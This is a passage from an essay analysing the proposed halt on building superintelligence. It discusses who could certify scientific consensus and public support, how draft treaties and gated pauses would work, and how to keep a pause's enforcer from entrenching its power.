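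The Statement's sponsors didn't say who would certify the consensus. One candidate is the UN-backed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which warned in September 2026 that existing safeguards were "unravelling". But Aguirre (2026) notes in *Statement* that in the same week President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, so the United States might well ignore the panel's verdict. A legislature could instead commission a yearly survey of researchers and fix the question, the population and the required level of agreement in advance. The surveyors would then have almost as little to decide as Ulysses's crew. But the choice of population might determine the result, since people who build AI systems may answer differently from people who study how to control them.

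Public support is easier to measure but just as easy to misread. Hardin's press release reports a poll in which 5% of Americans supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, then president of the Future of Life Institute, concluded that 95% don't want a race to superintelligence, which counts everyone who did not choose that one answer as an opponent. Campaigners who interpret polls so favorably to their cause should not certify public support, and neither should AI companies. A referendum would be harder to misread, but the sponsors also left open which public they meant. If only Americans voted, they could choose to build a system that endangers people in Nigeria.

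Mowshowitz signed the Statement and defended it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. One of his readers asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both conditions. Nobody seriously expected cellphones to wipe out humanity, so the comparison is weak in that respect. But people often come to accept a technology by living with it, which a ban prevents.

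Because the prohibition ends only when both conditions hold, either scientists or the public can keep it going alone. If scientists are satisfied but the public is still afraid, the country loses the benefits of the technology by its own current choice. Only the reverse case, in which most people want superintelligence but scientists are unconvinced, resembles Ulysses at the mast. The prohibition would then bind a later majority for as long as the scientists disagreed, possibly forever. Its defenders would have to show that the majority's opponents are right about the danger, because the voters of 2027 cannot have consented to every standard that scientists might later adopt.

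Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty as one way to carry out the Statement, and they are more specific about the scientific conditions. Their possible conditions for lifting the halt include a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, established agreement that the methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored project to build the technology. World leaders might add requirements about unemployment or the concentration of power. The list does not include public support. The treaty's council of the United States and China would decide, so the Chinese public would have no vote and the American public would have only an indirect one.

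The computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signatory, denied that the Statement was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. On his reading it resembles the licensing of medicines, where a company must prove its product safe before selling it. This makes the Statement easier to defend, but it also removes most of the connection with Ulysses, because each refusal would rest on current evidence about a particular system rather than on an earlier promise.

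### Whether a pause could prevent its own end

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, objected to the Statement because of its conditions. In an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that he would have kept silent if it had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He worried about waiting until the technology was "proven safe", because he couldn't see how existing research would continue under such a rule. His objection surprised the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who had assumed that the sponsors included the conditions to win over people like Ball.

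Ball is right that if the prohibition also covers systems only slightly less capable than a superintelligence, scientists may never get the evidence they need to agree that a superintelligence would be controllable. In that case, a pause with release conditions becomes a permanent ban that nobody voted for.

Mowshowitz avoids this by reading the Statement narrowly. He thinks it covers only projects that might plausibly produce a superintelligence, so ordinary AI research could go on. He doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. But the narrower the prohibition, the closer developers will be to superintelligence when it first stops them, and the more tempted they will be to take one more step.

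Scher and colleagues would stop AI development before systems could automate AI research, and they call it an irresponsible gamble to rely on such systems to solve alignment. Carlsmith disagrees, arguing that human alignment researchers are few and slow. He sees the main purpose of a pause as allowing alignment research on real AI systems, including research done by AI, so a pause must leave researchers enough computing power and access to capable models. He also considers a proposal by Yudkowsky and Soares to use the time to make humans more intelligent first, which he expects to take more than a decade.

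Carlsmith would replace the single pause with a series of gates. Developers would have to meet a safety standard before each new level of capability, and the restrictions would still apply at the level after that. This solves much of Ball's problem, because each approved level provides evidence about the next. But every gate is also a new occasion to give in. Anthropic's policy had a similar structure, and the company loosened it step by step.

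Deciding who may end a pause is manageable within one country. A company shows its safety case to a regulator, who keeps its methods secret from competitors. Carlsmith points out that between rival states, an inspector who learns enough to approve an American system may also learn enough to help China copy it. Rivals may therefore find it much easier to agree to stop than to agree to restart. Some supporters would stop first and work out the approvals later, but Carlsmith warns that if the pause doesn't stop all development, those questions could soon become urgent.

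Neither of the Statement's conditions covers a pause that is failing. If an illegal project is about to succeed, a government might reasonably prefer to resume its own more careful work, and Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may face this choice. Evidence of such a project would probably come from intelligence agencies and be secret. A government that simply wanted to resume could claim to have such evidence, and its voters would have no way to check.

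### An enforcer that will not let go

Ulysses was lucky that his crew at the Sirens' island wanted to get home and needed their captain. They were less reliable later in the same book. Eurylochus, one of the two men who had tightened the ropes, persuaded the others to break their oath and kill the Sun god's cattle while Ulysses slept, and every man except Ulysses drowned. According to the University of Oxford's *Lester B. Pearson Inaugural Lecture*, Pelc also asked when self-imposed constraints become "a form of domination".

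The people who enforce a pause could come to dominate everyone else. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj argues that whoever controlled the world's supply of computing power would necessarily have great power, partly because the controls would have to be so severe. Supporters of a slowdown often weigh a large risk of catastrophe against a short delay, and on this view they omit the danger the slowdown itself creates. Ball likewise fears that only a global organisation with almost unchecked power could enforce the Statement.

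How serious this is depends on what the enforcer can do. Carlsmith is fairly relaxed about domestic regulators, because they can oversee a technology without building it, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. He worries much more about a single international project that both polices AI and develops it, or one country that uses military supremacy to impose a pause on the rest. Such an enforcer has a strong reason to keep the pause going for others, because ending it would mean giving up a monopoly. He also thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret research on algorithms would be frightening in itself.

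Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They propose shared control, narrow powers and openness as safeguards for their treaty. The comparison is fair and may justify setting up the council, but it doesn't explain what would make the council step down once the danger had passed. The record of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is discouraging. Its members had to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, and in 1995 they made it permanent. The five recognised nuclear powers had promised to pursue disarmament, but all five still have nuclear weapons.

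Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring transparency and adding sunset clauses. A sunset clause on the whole arrangement would end the pause along with the enforcer's powers, which would be bad if the danger remained. A legislature can instead keep the prohibition in force and let only the agency's special powers, such as searching data centers, lapse every few years unless it renews them. If those powers lapsed, ordinary police and courts could still enforce the prohibition, though less well. The legislature could also forbid the agency to build or use the banned systems, and let it give evidence about lifting the pause but not vote on it.

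These precautions work within a country because the legislature has authority over the agency and can refuse to renew its powers, but no one has that authority over a council of the United States and China. Smaller states could make it a condition of joining that the council's authority over them would lapse on a set date unless they renewed it. They would have to do this while the two powers still needed their cooperation.
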